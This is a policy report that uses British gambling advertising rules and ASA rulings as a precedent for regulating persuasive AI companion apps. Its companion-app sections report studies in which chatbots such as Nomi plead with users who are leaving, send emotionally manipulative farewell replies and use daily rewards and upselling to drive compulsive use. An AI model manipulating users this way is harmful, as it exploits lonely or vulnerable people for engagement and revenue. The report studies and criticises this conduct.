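# Gambling advertising rules as a precedent for governing persuasive AI

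## What are gambling advertising rules, and why compare them with rules for AI?

Gambling advertising rules are the laws, licence conditions and advertising codes that limit how businesses promote gambling. They govern what an advertisement may claim, who may see it, and what free bets or bonuses it may offer. Great Britain lets gambling companies advertise widely within such limits, which several bodies write and enforce. Some companies that sell conversational AI now use rewards and emotional appeals similar to those in gambling advertising, so the British experience is worth examining when considering how to regulate them.

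### A bet every day and a visit every day

In February 2026 the bookmaker BoyleSports launched a four-week promotion called "Bank Builder Jackpot". A customer who bet at least £10 on four days of a week earned a £5 free bet for the Cheltenham horse-racing festival. Betting on five or six days added another free bet for the following week, and betting on all seven earned a share of a £10,000 cash pool. To qualify for the pool every week, a customer had to bet on 28 days in a row and stake at least £280.

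The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which rules on complaints under the UK advertising codes, investigated an ad on the Racing Post website for the offer. BoyleSports responded with data showing that in a typical week only about 2.5% of qualifying customers had bet on all seven days, and that its customers were already frequent bettors, averaging 5.6 betting days a week before the promotion and six during it. In its ruling, *BoyleSports (Gibraltar) Ltd* (2026), the ASA accepted that daily betting was not typical but still found against the company, because the mechanics of the offer encouraged frequent and repetitive gambling. This report uses "mechanics test" to mean judging an offer by the behaviour its terms reward, rather than by its wording or measured effect.

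The other case comes from AI companion apps. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) tested five popular ones with a fixed script, first as a new user and then as a paying one. Three of the apps, Replika, Linky and Paradot, gave the user in-app currency (virtual money to spend inside the app) for the first visit of each day. When the researchers wrote that they would unsubscribe and delete the app, Linky's character asked why. Nomi's reply included the words "Wait, please don't go!" and an appeal to the friendship.

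Those single messages cannot show how common such replies are. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) estimated the rate in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They had a language model play the user, chat briefly with six apps and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none, which suggests that companies can build a companion that lets people leave.

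### Some terms

An operator here is a business licensed to offer gambling, and a provider is a company that offers an AI system to the public. An inducement is a benefit that an operator offers to get someone to gamble or keep gambling. The British licence rule on rewards and bonuses, the Gambling Commission's *5.1.1*, is broader and applies to any arrangement under which a customer may receive "money, goods, services or any other advantage".

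*Socially responsible incentives* (Rajania, 2025), a Gambling Commission guide for operators, splits an incentive into an activity the customer must complete and a reward for completing it. Logging on to an app counts as an activity, even without a bet, and one of Rajania's examples is a free daily game that customers play after logging on. Operators may run such a game under this rule as long as its gambling prizes all come from one type of gambling. British gambling regulators are therefore already familiar with rewards for turning up each day, like those the companion apps give, and do not ban them as such.

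A companion chatbot is an AI system designed for an ongoing personal relationship with its user. California's SB 243 uses a similar definition. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the law covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over many interactions. Upselling means steering a user towards buying more, or towards a more expensive version. Compulsive use is use that continues against the person's own wishes or interests. Heavy use alone is not compulsive, since some people talk to a chatbot every evening and are glad they did.

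### Who does what in Britain

The rules start with the *Gambling Act 2005*, which sets three objectives in section 1: keeping crime out of gambling, keeping gambling fair and open, and "protecting children and other vulnerable persons from being harmed or exploited by gambling". The Act created no general ban on gambling advertising, but it lets the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, regulate the form, content, timing and location of gambling ads if both Houses of Parliament approve the regulations.

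The Gambling Commission, the statutory body that licenses operators, has a duty to pursue those objectives. It also expects gambling businesses to deliver them, according to its publication *The licensing objectives*. Its main instrument is the Licence Conditions and Codes of Practice (the licence code), parts of which are very specific. For example, operators may not set a wagering requirement of more than ten times a bonus, so a customer with a £10 bonus need stake no more than £100 before withdrawing winnings from it. An operator that breaches this rule can face a financial penalty, lose its licence or be prosecuted.

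Advertising content has its own rulebooks. The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) writes the CAP Code for non-broadcast advertising, including websites, social media and direct marketing, and a sister committee, BCAP, writes the BCAP Code for television and radio. Section 16 of the CAP Code and section 17 of the BCAP Code cover gambling. Section 16 mainly requires gambling marketing to be socially responsible, with particular regard to children, young persons and other vulnerable persons. CAP advises marketers that "vulnerable" includes people whose judgement is impaired, for example by addiction, and people at risk of gambling more than they can afford or want to. Section 16 also covers affiliates, the third parties that operators pay to send them customers.

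The ASA applies both codes but does not license operators. In the BoyleSports case, it ruled only that the ad "must not appear again in the form investigated". However, the licence code requires operators to follow the advertising codes, so an operator that ignores the ASA risks action by the Gambling Commission.

| Body | What it works with | What it can do about gambling promotion |
|---|---|---|
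| Parliament and the Secretary of State | The Gambling Act 2005 and regulations under it | Restrict or ban kinds of advertising by law |
| Gambling Commission | Operators' licences and the licence code | Set rules for bonuses; penalise an operator; suspend or revoke its licence |
| CAP and BCAP | The text of the advertising codes | Write and tighten rules on the content and targeting of ads |
| ASA | Individual ads | Rule that an ad breaks a code and order the advertiser to stop running it; refer unlicensed operators to the Gambling Commission |
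| Ofcom, the communications regulator | Television and radio | Set the standards that broadcast gambling ads must meet |
| Local authorities | Premises such as betting shops | License premises in line with the Act's objectives |

Only Parliament can impose some restrictions on gambling advertising. In 2026 the House of Lords Liaison Committee asked whether CAP had considered banning gambling promotions by influencers. The ASA answered that CAP had not, because it has no power to impose such a sweeping ban.

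The BoyleSports case shows how much can depend on which body holds a rule. Until 19 January 2026, the licence code barred any benefit that depended on gambling "with a pre-determined frequency", which on a plain reading describes a reward for betting on four days a week. The Gambling Commission's *Proposed changes to Licence Conditions and Codes of Practice* explains why the Commission removed that rule. It wanted to replace the rule with a ban on incentives that lead to "excessive intensity" of gambling. Industry respondents asked what that meant, and other respondents feared that operators would exploit a vague rule. The Commission agreed that the phrase was too hard to define and dropped it, but still deleted the old rule because nobody had objected to the deletion. It pointed to the advertising rules as one of the remaining protections. The BoyleSports promotion began three weeks after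 the deletion took effect, so the case depended on the CAP Code's general ban on encouraging irresponsible or harmful gambling.

### From unstimulated demand to advertising within limits

British policy was much stricter before the 2005 Act. Hornle and Carran (2018), in *A Sieve that Does Hold a Little Water*, describe how policymakers accepted some gambling advertising as a way to steer people who already wanted to gamble away from illegal games and the crime around them. Advertising was meant to meet this "unstimulated demand" without creating new demand.

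The 2005 Act dropped that principle. It treated gambling as a legitimate form of entertainment that operators should be free to advertise, within the terms of their licences and a duty of social responsibility. It also ended the prohibition on advertising the harder forms of gambling. Hornle and Carran describe the change as a shift from limiting demand to reducing harm at the margin by protecting the most vulnerable consumers. The Act came fully into effect in September 2007, and a further Act in 2014 extended British licensing to more of the online operators that advertise to British customers from abroad.

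Hornle and Carran cite industry figures that annual spending on gambling ads rose from £150 million in 2010 to £235 million in 2013. In 2012 the average adult in the UK saw about 630 gambling ads, and the average child aged 4 to 15 saw about 211.

Hornle and Carran describe three broad ways to control advertising. Regulators can ban it for certain products or in certain media, use placement rules to keep it away from children and vulnerable people, or set standards for its content. Since 2005 Britain has relied mostly on placement rules and content standards. Other European countries have gone further with bans, and National Elf Service's *All bets are off?* describes how widely their rules now differ. Italy and Belgium ban most gambling advertising, and the Netherlands bans it on television, on radio and in public places.

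### Persuading, upselling and fostering compulsive use

"Manipulative AI" is too vague a term to regulate because it covers at least three behaviours, and gambling law has a different kind of rule for each.

Persuading means changing what someone believes or does by argument or appeal. The provider need not earn anything from it. For example, a chatbot might talk a user into a political opinion, or out of logging off. The closest counterpart in gambling is the list of messages that section 16 of the CAP Code bans. Operators may not suggest, for example, that gambling offers an escape from loneliness or depression. Section 16 sets no such limit on companion apps, and Paradot's app store description, which Rauh and colleagues quote, promises "support, companionship, solace".

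Companion apps upsell by prompting users to pay for upgrades. When Rauh and colleagues followed a notice in Paradot that their character was creating memories, the app asked them to buy an upgrade before they could read any. In Replika, the companion's avatar appears in the background of the subscription screen. Gambling operators have long steered customers from one product to another in a comparable way, with offers such as "Bet £5 to get 20 free spins", which takes a sports bettor into casino games. The licence code has banned these mixed-product promotions since January 2026.

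An app can foster compulsive use without making an argument or selling anything. Linky sent the researchers dozens of notifications a day, and to turn them off they had to find at least four settings on two screens. Linky, Paradot and Replika all track the user's "relationship" with a character in levels, and reaching a new level unlocks features. The parallel gambling rule is the one against encouraging frequent or repetitive play, which BoyleSports was found to have broken.

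A single feature can do more than one of these things. Linky put its daily reward on the subscription screen, so users who came back each day to collect it also saw the subscription prices.

### What makes the comparison plausible

Gambling operators and companion chatbot companies both deal with the same person again and again. A billboard reaches whoever walks past, but an operator with a customer's account can see what that customer bets on and send a matching offer. A companion chatbot has its conversations with the user to draw on. Even the apps in Rauh and colleagues' study that gave no daily reward nudged users to come back, with notifications or with messages in which the character said it was worried about their absence.

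Revenue also tends to rise with use in both industries. Gambling operators earn from what customers stake, and De Freitas and colleagues say companion apps earn more from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases when people stay longer and do not cancel. The link is clearest in HiWaifu, which plays a full-screen video ad every time the user opens a chat.

Gambling can harm a small group badly while the average customer seems fine. The House of Lords Library (2026) reports that 4% of British adults who had gambled in the previous year scored as problem gamblers on a standard screening questionnaire, rising to 10.4% among those aged 18 to 24. Because averages can hide this harm, Hornle and Carran argue that regulators should assess advertising from the standpoint of the people it harms rather than the population as a whole. Something similar may hold for companion chatbots, though the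 evidence is thinner. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which a small percentage of users disclosed a mental health crisis to their AI companion, and the replies were often inadequate and sometimes potentially harmful.

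## Which messages and inducements do the rules forbid?

In Britain, Section 16 of the CAP Code limits what a gambling ad may show or suggest, and the licence code limits how an operator may design an offer. The licence code's limits are mostly numbers and categories, so an operator can usually check an offer against them before launch. Section 16 relies on general words such as "irresponsible" and "vulnerable", and advertisers have to work out from the ASA's rulings what those words mean in practice.

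### What an ad may not suggest

Rule 16.1 requires gambling ads to be socially responsible in general. Under rule 16.2, the ASA applies the spirit of the section as well as its letter, even to ads that never show or mention a gambling product. Rule 16.3 lists seventeen things gambling ads must not do. Many concern image. Ads may not link gambling to seduction or toughness, present it as a rite of passage, put it ahead of family or work, or suggest that gambling alone is better than gambling with others.

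Most of these bans apply even when the message is true. A few hours of online bingo may well distract someone from being lonely, but an operator still cannot advertise it that way. Section 16 therefore goes further than a ban on misleading claims. This matters for persuasive AI because a chatbot can push a person towards a bad decision without making false claims.

The broadest rule, 16.3.1, bars ads from showing, excusing or promoting gambling that is irresponsible or "could lead to" harm to people's finances, relationships or emotions. The phrase "could lead to" means the ASA does not have to find that anyone was harmed. Most of the rulings described here rest on this rule, alone or with a narrower one.

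Rule 16.3.2 bans ads that exploit the susceptibilities, aspirations, credulity, inexperience or lack of knowledge of under-18s and other vulnerable people. In 2023 the ASA ruled against Jumpman Gaming's site Lights Camera Bingo for displaying "Hey! Come Back" in the browser tab of people who were leaving. According to the law firm CMS (2023), the ASA considered that people would take this, on a gambling website, as encouragement to return, and that it exploited the susceptibilities of vulnerable people. Jumpman argued that the message did less harm because it appeared only on desktop browsers and in Safari on iPhones, but the ASA rejected the argument.

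Companion chatbots make very similar pleas. Nomi's character pleaded with a user who was about to unsubscribe, and its plea was more personal than a line of text in a browser tab. British regulators have already accepted that pleading with someone who is leaving can be exploitative, at least when the product is gambling.

### Relief, money and jokes

Rule 16.3.3 bans any suggestion that gambling offers an escape from personal, professional or educational problems such as loneliness or depression. In advice that does not bind the ASA, CAP interprets the rule broadly to mean that operators may not present gambling as a source of company, comfort or help with personal troubles. Companion apps sell those things, so regulators could not apply this rule to AI unchanged.

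An ad can break the rule without mentioning loneliness or any serious problem. In August 2026 the betting app Midnite was found to have done so in a campaign about things that fail to work, which had run on television, video-on-demand and radio in April and May. In one ad, a man struggled with a supermarket scanner, the lights in a hotel room, a vending machine and finally a betting app labelled "Grandad's bookie", while a vein pulsed in his head. The ad ended with a song saying that Midnite could not fix the rest, but that its betting app was "actually pretty good". The campaign drew 125 complaints.

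Midnite argued that the joke was about reliable software, that the annoyances were trivial, and that the characters changed clothes between scenes, so the scenes did not show one terrible day. Clearcast, which vets British television ads before broadcast, had approved the two television ads, and Radiocentre, its counterpart for radio, defended the radio one. The ASA agreed that each frustration was minor. But it considered that the series of failures built up a sense of stress, and that the app, coming straight afterwards, seemed to offer some relief from it. It concluded that the ads presented gambling as a way to cope and that all five broke the rules.

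The decision is debatable, since two experienced vetting bodies had watched or heard the same material and took it as a joke about bad software. But it establishes that the ASA judges an ad's overall impression, including the order of scenes and a cartoonish tone, and will not clear an ad just because each sentence in it is harmless.

Rule 16.3.4 bars ads from suggesting that gambling can solve financial concerns, replace a job or provide financial security. CAP's example of a clear breach is an in-app ad for the casino game Wolf Gold that claimed players could "solve their financial problems" and pay off loans. The ASA upheld the complaint even though an affiliate of Rank Digital Gaming had created and published the ad without the operator's approval.

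In December 2024 PokerStars posted a comic video on Instagram in which two influencers each had £100 and ten spins on a slot machine. One finished with £662.50 and the other with £240. The man who finished with less told the camera that he had "invested" £100 and turned it into £240 through his skill at slots. He had also blown on his finger before pressing the button and won. In March 2025 the ASA ruled that the video created a false sense of guaranteed success, because even the man who lost the contest made money, and that calling slots an investment encouraged people to take the decision to gamble lightly. PokerStars admitted the breach and said it had published the video by mistake.

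The ASA ruled on a different joke on 8 April 2026 (date from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). Gecko Play, a gambling website, had run an Instagram ad in which a stand-up comedian compared gambling to eating pistachios, because a good one makes you want another and a bad one makes you want a good one even more. Two people complained. The operator said the line was about unpredictable outcomes, but accepted that others could read it differently and took the ad down. The ASA thought consumers would take the joke to mean that gambling is compulsive and hard to stop, and would hear the second half as a reference to betting again after a loss. It also thought the audience's laughter made light of both.

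The comedian's remark describes fairly accurately why people find it hard to stop, and it could have appeared in a public-health film. It counted against Gecko Play because an operator used it to sell gambling. The ad also carried an 18+ sign, the GambleAware logo and a line warning that gambling can be addictive, but the ASA held that none of this altered the overall impression. The PokerStars and Midnite ads had carried responsible-gambling messages too. None of these cases gives an AI provider reason to expect that a standing disclaimer would excuse manipulative messages.

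### Appeal to under-18s, and characters without an age

Rule 16.3.12 bans ads likely to appeal strongly to under-18s, including through the people or characters in them. The ASA decides this case by case. It banned Instagram betting posts featuring the footballers Harry Kane and Erling Haaland, but reasoned differently about Thierry Henry. Focus Gaming News' *UK watchdog bans "irresponsible" Instagram betting posts* explains that Henry had retired in 2014 and worked mainly for an American network that British viewers cannot get, and that his clips on British television tended towards long tactical discussion, which the ASA thought appealed to adults.

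Gambling ads can also be banned for using cartoons that appeal to children. Osborne Clarke describes three banned ads by the games company Play'n GO, featuring an Easter bunny in a superhero outfit, a robot DJ and three anime-style princesses. Play'n GO argued that children might like the pictures but would not care about the slot games they advertised. The ASA rejected this argument. In a separate case, it cleared an emoji puzzle because the vast majority of its 32 emojis depicted everyday objects or symbols. In June 2025 it upheld two complaints about the branding of "Ladbucks", a rewards scheme run by the bookmaker Ladbrokes, but later reversed the ruling.

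The betting company Midnite posted an AI-generated video on X in which the footballer Trent Alexander-Arnold gave a parody farewell speech to his Liverpool teammates. The law firm Wiggin reports in *Your 'editorial' content may well be an 'advert'* that the ASA found a breach, even though the footage was AI-generated, because Alexander-Arnold himself appeals strongly to under-18s.

A second Midnite case went further, because its character was AI-generated and based on no real person. Under rule 16.3.14, no one who is or seems to be under 25 may gamble or play a significant role in a gambling ad, with a narrow exception for pages where customers can place a bet directly. On 3 July 2026 TikTok carried a paid ad in which an excited young man used a betting app and urged viewers to bet £10 on a World Cup match and get £30 in free bets. Midnite's affiliate Limay Media, which had made the character,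 said it had intended to depict an adult. It blamed an isolated human error for skipping its usual sign-off, and it removed the ad within hours. Midnite said it had never approved the ad and ended the affiliate's contract. *ASA Upholds Complaint Over Midnite Affiliate's TikTok Ad* (Mullan, 2026) gives the fullest account.

The ASA ruled against both companies on 16 September. It concluded that the character seemed to be in his late teens or early twenties, citing his smooth skin, boyish hairstyle and animated manner. It also said it had seen no evidence that the prompt specified an age of 25 or over.

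A fictional character has no date of birth to check, so the ruling depended entirely on the "seems to be" half of the rule. The remark about the prompt gives advertisers who generate people with AI a reason to keep their prompts, though a prompt specifying a 30-year-old would probably not have changed the outcome for a character who still looked 19. Providers of companion chatbots similarly choose how old their characters look and sound, and the ruling offers a workable way to assess that choice by how old the characters seem.

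### Limits on bonuses since January 2026

On 19 January 2026 a new version of rule 5.1.1 of the licence code took effect. Duncalf (2026), in *Reminder*, a note for clients of the law firm Harris Hagan, reproduces the text. Operators must give clear, fair and accessible terms for any incentive, and the rule then bans four features outright:

- a wagering requirement of more than ten times the bonus
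- more than one type of gambling product (betting, casino, bingo or lottery) within a single incentive
- a reward that grows, or changes, if the customer completes the required gambling early
- free or subsidised travel or accommodation, offered to draw a customer to particular premises, on terms that depend directly on how much that customer is likely to gamble

Operators may not increase a bonus for customers who reach the required stake early. For example, an operator may offer a £10 bonus to customers who stake £50 within a week, but may not raise it to £20 for those who do so by Tuesday.

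The ban on mixed-product promotions covers more than offers of free spins for placing a sports bet. Duncalf's examples of forbidden offers include "Bet £5 and get a £5 free bet and 20 free spins", where the prize itself covers two products, and an offer that lets customers spend £10 on any product but rewards them only with free bets. An operator may still give a £10 credit to spend on any product, even if the customer earned it by betting on football. According to CMS's *Gambling Commission introduces ban on mixed product promotional offers* (2025), an operator may also put a betting bonus and a casino bonus in the same email if the customer has opted in to email marketing for both.

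The ban removes the reward for moving from betting to casino games, but a bettor can still move and an operator can still suggest it. The Gambling Commission reasoned that mixed offers confuse consumers and make harm more likely. CMS's *Ban on mixed-product gambling incentives coming into force soon* reports that respondents to the consultation had concerns about the evidence for this, but the Commission decided it was sufficient.

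The Commission consulted on banning wagering requirements completely or capping them at one, five or ten times the bonus, and chose ten, the loosest option. CMS reports that this was partly for competition reasons, because large operators can afford to offer generous bonuses with few conditions and smaller ones cannot. It says the Commission also worried that some customers looking for high-value offers would go to illegal sites. The cap was still a reduction, because some operators had required customers to stake a bonus 60 times.

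### What a bonus is worth

Some arithmetic makes clear what the cap does. Suppose an operator credits a bonus B, the customer must stake it k times before withdrawing anything, and the games have a house edge h, meaning the share of each stake that the operator keeps on average. The customer stakes kB in total and loses khB of it on average. The bonus is therefore worth about

B − khB = B(1 − kh).

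With a £10 bonus and a 5% edge, a customer at the legal maximum of k = 10 stakes £100, loses about £5 and ends up with about £5. At k = 20 the customer stakes £200 and loses about £10, so the bonus is worth nothing. The next table repeats the calculation for other values.

| Times the bonus must be staked | Total staked | Worth at a 2% edge | Worth at a 5% edge | Worth at a 10% edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
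| 1 | £10 | £9.80 | £9.50 | £9 |
| 10 (the cap) | £100 | £8 | £5 | nothing |
| 20 | £200 | £6 | nothing | nothing |
| 60 | £600 | nothing | nothing | nothing |

A bonus loses all its expected value when k, the number of times it must be wagered, reaches 1/h, where h is the house edge. At a 5% edge that happens at 20, which is above the legal cap, but at a 10% edge a bonus at the cap is worth roughly nothing.

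The formula assumes that the edge is the same on every stake, that the customer stakes exactly the required amount and then stops, and that the bonus turns into cash at the end. It gives only an average, which hides large differences between lucky and unlucky customers. It also leaves out customers who lose the whole bonus early. They have nothing left to stake, so the average total staked is below kB and the bonus is worth somewhat more than the formula gives. Even the 60-times bonus had some value, because it gave customers a slim chance of a win.

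In the other direction, the formula leaves out customers who lose the bonus and then deposit their own money to keep gambling. For someone at risk, that is probably the most important effect, and it can't be calculated from the bonus's terms alone.

The effect of the cap also depends on which funds the operator multiplies. Wiggin reminds operators to apply wagering requirements to the bonus funds only. If an operator counted a £10 deposit as well as the £10 bonus, a requirement of 10 would make the customer stake £200, as much as a requirement of 20 on the bonus alone.

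The cap also shortens play. A customer betting £1 a spin needs 100 spins to clear a £10 bonus, compared with 600 under the old 60-times terms. This may matter more than the £5, because customers partway through a requirement have a reason to keep playing even if they aren't enjoying it.

### The BoyleSports ruling

Neither the cap nor the mixed-product ban touched BoyleSports' "Bank Builder Jackpot". Customers qualified by betting on selected sports, their rewards were free bets and cash, and the operator attached no wagering requirement. With the old frequency rule gone from the licence code, the case turned entirely on section 16. These were the terms for each week, with the smallest total stake that met them:

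| Days with at least £10 in qualifying bets | Least the customer had to stake | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | £40 | £5 free bet for the Cheltenham Festival |
| 5 | £50 | The Cheltenham free bet and a £5 free bet the next week |
| 6 | £60 | The Cheltenham free bet and a £10 free bet the next week |
| 7 | £70 | The Cheltenham free bet and an equal share of £10,000 in cash |

A customer could get the full £60 in the headline "up to £60 in free bets" only by betting on six days in each of the four weeks, staking at least £240.

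BoyleSports defended the design as cautious. The qualifying stake was fixed, so nobody could earn more by betting more on a given day. Customers did not have to opt in, bet on consecutive days for the lower rewards, or take part in more than one week. The ad had no countdowns and no pictures of people winning. But the fixed stake also counts against the design, because customers could earn more only by betting on more days. Three days of betting earned nothing, and each day of £10 bets from the fourth to the sixth added £5 in free bets.

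The operator also relied on its customer data. It suggested that the knockout stages of the Champions League and the T20 Cricket World Cup could have contributed to the small rise in betting days, from 5.6 a week to six. About 0.5% of those who placed at least one qualifying bet qualified on all 28 days. The average stake on racing and football was £15.97, comfortably above the £10 threshold, which BoyleSports took to mean that nobody had to raise their usual stake. (An average of six betting days sits oddly with only about 2.5% of qualifying customers reaching the seven-day tier, presumably because many of those days fell short of the £10 condition on that day's qualifying sport.)

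The ASA acknowledged these figures and upheld the challenge (SBC News, 29 July 2026). It reasoned that even the lowest tier encouraged people to bet on most days of the week, and that anyone who bet on five or six days would have to bet on some consecutive days. The rewards also brought people back, because customers had to use the next-week free bets the following week and the Cheltenham free bets expired five days after the promotion closed.

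The ASA also gave the average stake little weight. A customer who places a single £20 bet each week raises the average above £10, but would still have to double their weekly spending, to £40 over four days, to earn the smallest reward. So the ASA judged the promotion by how it worked, regardless of what the typical customer had done.

### Does the ASA need evidence of harm?

The law firm Wiggin (2026) called the decision "regulatory overreach", arguing that the ASA had disregarded evidence of what customers did in favour of what the ad could theoretically encourage. The ASA had found the ad through its own monitoring, and no member of the public had complained. Wiggin said BoyleSports had merely rewarded customers for what they were already doing. Wiggin also complained that the ASA keeps telling operators what is wrong with their promotions but never describes one that would pass.

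Rule 16.3.1 covers ads that encourage behaviour that "could lead to" harm, so evidence that an operator's average customer was unaffected does not show that its ad complied. The data were also weak because they had no comparison group and measured betting days, which reveal little about losses. An average for people who already bet on most days of the week is also a poor way to detect the few who get into trouble. Some of the rise from 5.6 to six days may well be an artefact, because BoyleSports selected these customers for being active during the promotion, and people picked that way tend to show more betting days in that period than before it. That helps the operator a little, but it also confirms that the figures could not have settled the matter either way.

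An operator can read its own terms before it launches an offer, but it cannot know how customers will respond until the offer has run. A test based on measured effects would therefore provide less of the predictability Wiggin wants than the mechanics test does. It would also favour operators in any dispute, since they hold the data.

It is also unclear why a bookmaker would pay £10,000 a week in cash, plus free bets, for behaviour it did not expect to change. It may have wanted to stop regular customers from moving to rivals, a legitimate aim that does not require anyone to bet more. But that aim alone makes it hard to explain why the terms paid for each extra day.

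Wiggin's point about guidance is stronger. The phrase "more days of a promotional week than not" suggests a threshold of about four days in seven, but the ASA has not set one, so an operator planning a three-day offer would have to guess whether it complies. A test that ignores measured effects will also catch some offers that do no harm. That seems tolerable when the consequence is the loss of one ad, but it would be harder to accept if the same reasoning led straight to a large fine.

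An earlier case than BoyleSports involved William Hill, whose slot machines printed vouchers on 3 April 2025 that offered customers a £5 "cash match". According to CMS's *ASA ruling against William Hill for same-day "cash match" voucher* and a summary published by Chambers, a legal directory, the machine issued the voucher at 11:51. The customer could use it only between 17:20 and 23:59 that day, and only if they had staked at least £50 before 17:20. The ASA found that this encouraged people to stay longer or to come back the same day.

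It relied there on rule 8.5 of the CAP Code, which bans promotions that encourage excessive consumption or irresponsible use. The rule is in the code's general section on promotional marketing, so it applies beyond gambling. An AI provider that advertised a promotion to British users could in principle fall under it today, although whether a chatbot's own messages count as advertising is a separate and difficult question.

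In November 2026 the ASA applied the same reasoning to a casino. It banned a display ad for Casumo's "Spinumo" daily missions because the ad encouraged frequent and repetitive gambling (Tupikova, 2026, *ASA Bans Casumo Spinumo Ad for Encouraging Repetitive Gambling*). The missions depended on deposits (Johnny K., 2026, *ASA Bans Casumo Promotion Over Repeated Gambling Risks*), unlike the free daily game that Rajania's guidance for operators permits, where the customer only has to log on.

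The distinction is useful for companion apps because the mechanics test only identifies which behaviour an offer rewards. Somebody still has to decide whether more of that behaviour is dangerous. British regulators take the danger of daily betting as given, after long experience. Replika, Linky and Paradot reward daily visits, which a regulator could easily see from their terms, but the regulator would need other evidence to judge whether daily visits to a chatbot are bad for people.

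### Other countries

American states regulate inducements mainly by regulating their wording. Each state has made its own sports betting rules since the Supreme Court struck down the federal ban, and *How Should Regulators Address Sports Betting Advertisements?* in The Regulatory Review describes several of them. New Jersey requires a problem-gambling helpline on every ad, and New York prescribes the language and format of disclosures. Massachusetts prohibits operators from calling a promotion "free" if customers must risk their own money. In 2023 its gaming commission fined Penn Sports Interactive $25,000 over a "Can't Lose Parlay" (a parlay is a combined bet that pays out only if every part wins). The commission found the name misleading because every bet carries risk.

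Massachusetts would probably have treated the BoyleSports promotion differently. British regulators accepted the phrase "free bets" for rewards that cost a customer at least £40 in stakes, but objected to the pattern of betting. Massachusetts would presumably have objected to the word "free", and BoyleSports could have satisfied that rule by renaming the reward and keeping the structure. A rule about wording is simpler to apply, but a company can more easily satisfy it without changing anything that matters. American regulators have less freedom than British ones to go beyond such rules, because the First Amendment protects commercial speech. Mark Conrad, a law scholar at Fordham University whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, accepts that a complete ban on broadcast gambling ads would be unconstitutional and proposes limiting them to late at night.

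Other places restrict the advertising of inducements in general. Ontario's internet gaming standards bar operators from advertising bonuses, credits or other inducements to the general public. Operators may display these offers on their own gambling sites, and may send them directly to players who have actively consented. New South Wales also bans ads that offer the public an inducement to gamble or to open a betting account. Since 2019, Australia's national framework for online betting has banned companies from offering any reward for opening an account or referring a friend.

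These bans keep all such offers off billboards and newspaper websites, so regulators do not have to decide how many betting days are too many. They most help people who do not gamble yet or have stopped. People who already hold an account can still receive offers. In Ontario, operators can send offers only to players who have agreed to receive them, and that group probably includes some of the people who find a bonus hardest to refuse.

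## How are vulnerable people protected, and does their consent count?

British online operators must get a customer's permission before they send marketing by phone, email or text. They must also monitor how each customer gambles and stop the marketing when there are strong signs of harm, even if the customer agreed to it. Permission is a reasonable safeguard for people who can weigh an offer and turn it down, but it does much less to protect someone who would agree to anything to keep gambling. The courts are still deciding whether that person's agreement counts.

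### Markers of harm

The duty to watch customers comes from the Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction*, provision 3.4.3 of the licence code. It applies to most online betting, casino and bingo licences. Monitoring starts when the customer opens an account and must cover at least seven kinds of evidence:

- how much the customer spends
- patterns in that spending
- time spent gambling
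- gambling behaviour
- contact that the customer starts
- use of gambling management tools
- account indicators

Depositing again within minutes of losing would fall under spending patterns. Emailing customer service to say the losses have got out of hand would fall under customer contact, and may be the clearest sign. The operator must also consider what else might make a person vulnerable, such as a bereavement, and act on it.

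The system must flag a customer in time for staff to step in, and the response must match the number and strength of the markers. At low levels, the operator might send a message suggesting a deposit limit. If that has no effect, the operator must do more. When the case calls for strong action, the operator must take it immediately, without trying milder steps first. It may have to close the account. The Gambling Commission says in its formal guidance that action works best when the operator spots harm early and responds quickly.

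The strictest part has applied since February 2023. Once a customer shows strong indicators of harm, the operator must prevent marketing to that customer and block new bonuses. This step must be automated, so it doesn't depend on staff who might hesitate to lose a valuable customer. The operator must then manually review each case and let the customer contest the decision. The provision makes no exception for customers who have opted in to marketing.

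Each operator defines "strong indicators" of harm for itself. The licence code sets a number for wagering requirements but no threshold for these indicators, so two operators could treat the same customer differently, and an operator that sets its threshold high keeps more people on its mailing list. The main numerical check compares the share of customers an operator interacts with to the problem-gambling rate that the Commission publishes for each activity. If that rate were 2%, an operator with 100,000 customers should be interacting with at least 2,000 of them. But the check only counts interactions, so an operator could pass it by contacting the wrong 2,000 people. The operator must separately assess whether its interactions work, for example through trials, and be able to show the Commission the results.

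Simple arithmetic shows why the threshold matters so much. Suppose 4,000 of an operator's 100,000 customers are being harmed, and the operator can run its detection system at either of two settings, with detection rates invented here for illustration.

| Setting | Harmed customers flagged | Other customers flagged | Share of flags that are right | Harmed customers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (flags 80% of the harmed, 10% of the rest) | 3,200 | 9,600 | 25% | 800 |
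| Strict (flags 40% of the harmed, 1% of the rest) | 1,600 | 960 | 63% | 2,400 |

At the sensitive setting, three flags in four are false alarms because most customers are fine, which is a good argument for a graded response. A message about deposit limits does almost no harm to the 9,600 people who didn't need it, but closing their accounts would be heavy-handed. Stopping marketing is a little harsher than sending the message, since a customer who is fine loses only some offers. An operator that took the duty seriously would probably stop marketing at a fairly sensitive setting and close accounts only at the strict one.

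### Self-exclusion and GAMSTOP

Customers can also bar themselves from gambling by self-excluding. The operator must then refuse their bets for the period they choose and take all reasonable steps to stop sending them marketing. Someone barred from only one website could open an account on another within minutes, so Britain has a free national register for online gambling, GAMSTOP. The licence code has required online operators to take part since 2020. People who register choose a minimum period of six months to five years and cannot cancel before it ends. After that, the bar stays in place until they ask GAMSTOP to lift it.

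*Calvert v William Hill* (2008) shows the weakness of barring a gambler from only one operator. A customer asked the bookmaker to close his access to telephone betting, but it failed to do so. The High Court still rejected his claim for his losses because it found that he would probably have ruined himself by betting elsewhere.

Self-exclusion gives a customer's earlier decision legal force over a later one. If somebody registers with GAMSTOP in January and tries to open a gambling account in March, operators must refuse, even though the person now consents to gamble. Nobody has to decide whether the March decision is free or compulsive, a question that has troubled the courts. But the register only helps people who recognise that they have a problem and act on it, and illegal sites do not check it.

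### High-spending customers

Many operators have run VIP schemes, which give their highest spenders benefits such as a personal account manager, bonuses or hospitality. These schemes put protection in direct conflict with revenue, because rising spending is both a reason to offer someone VIP status and one of the seven markers of harm.

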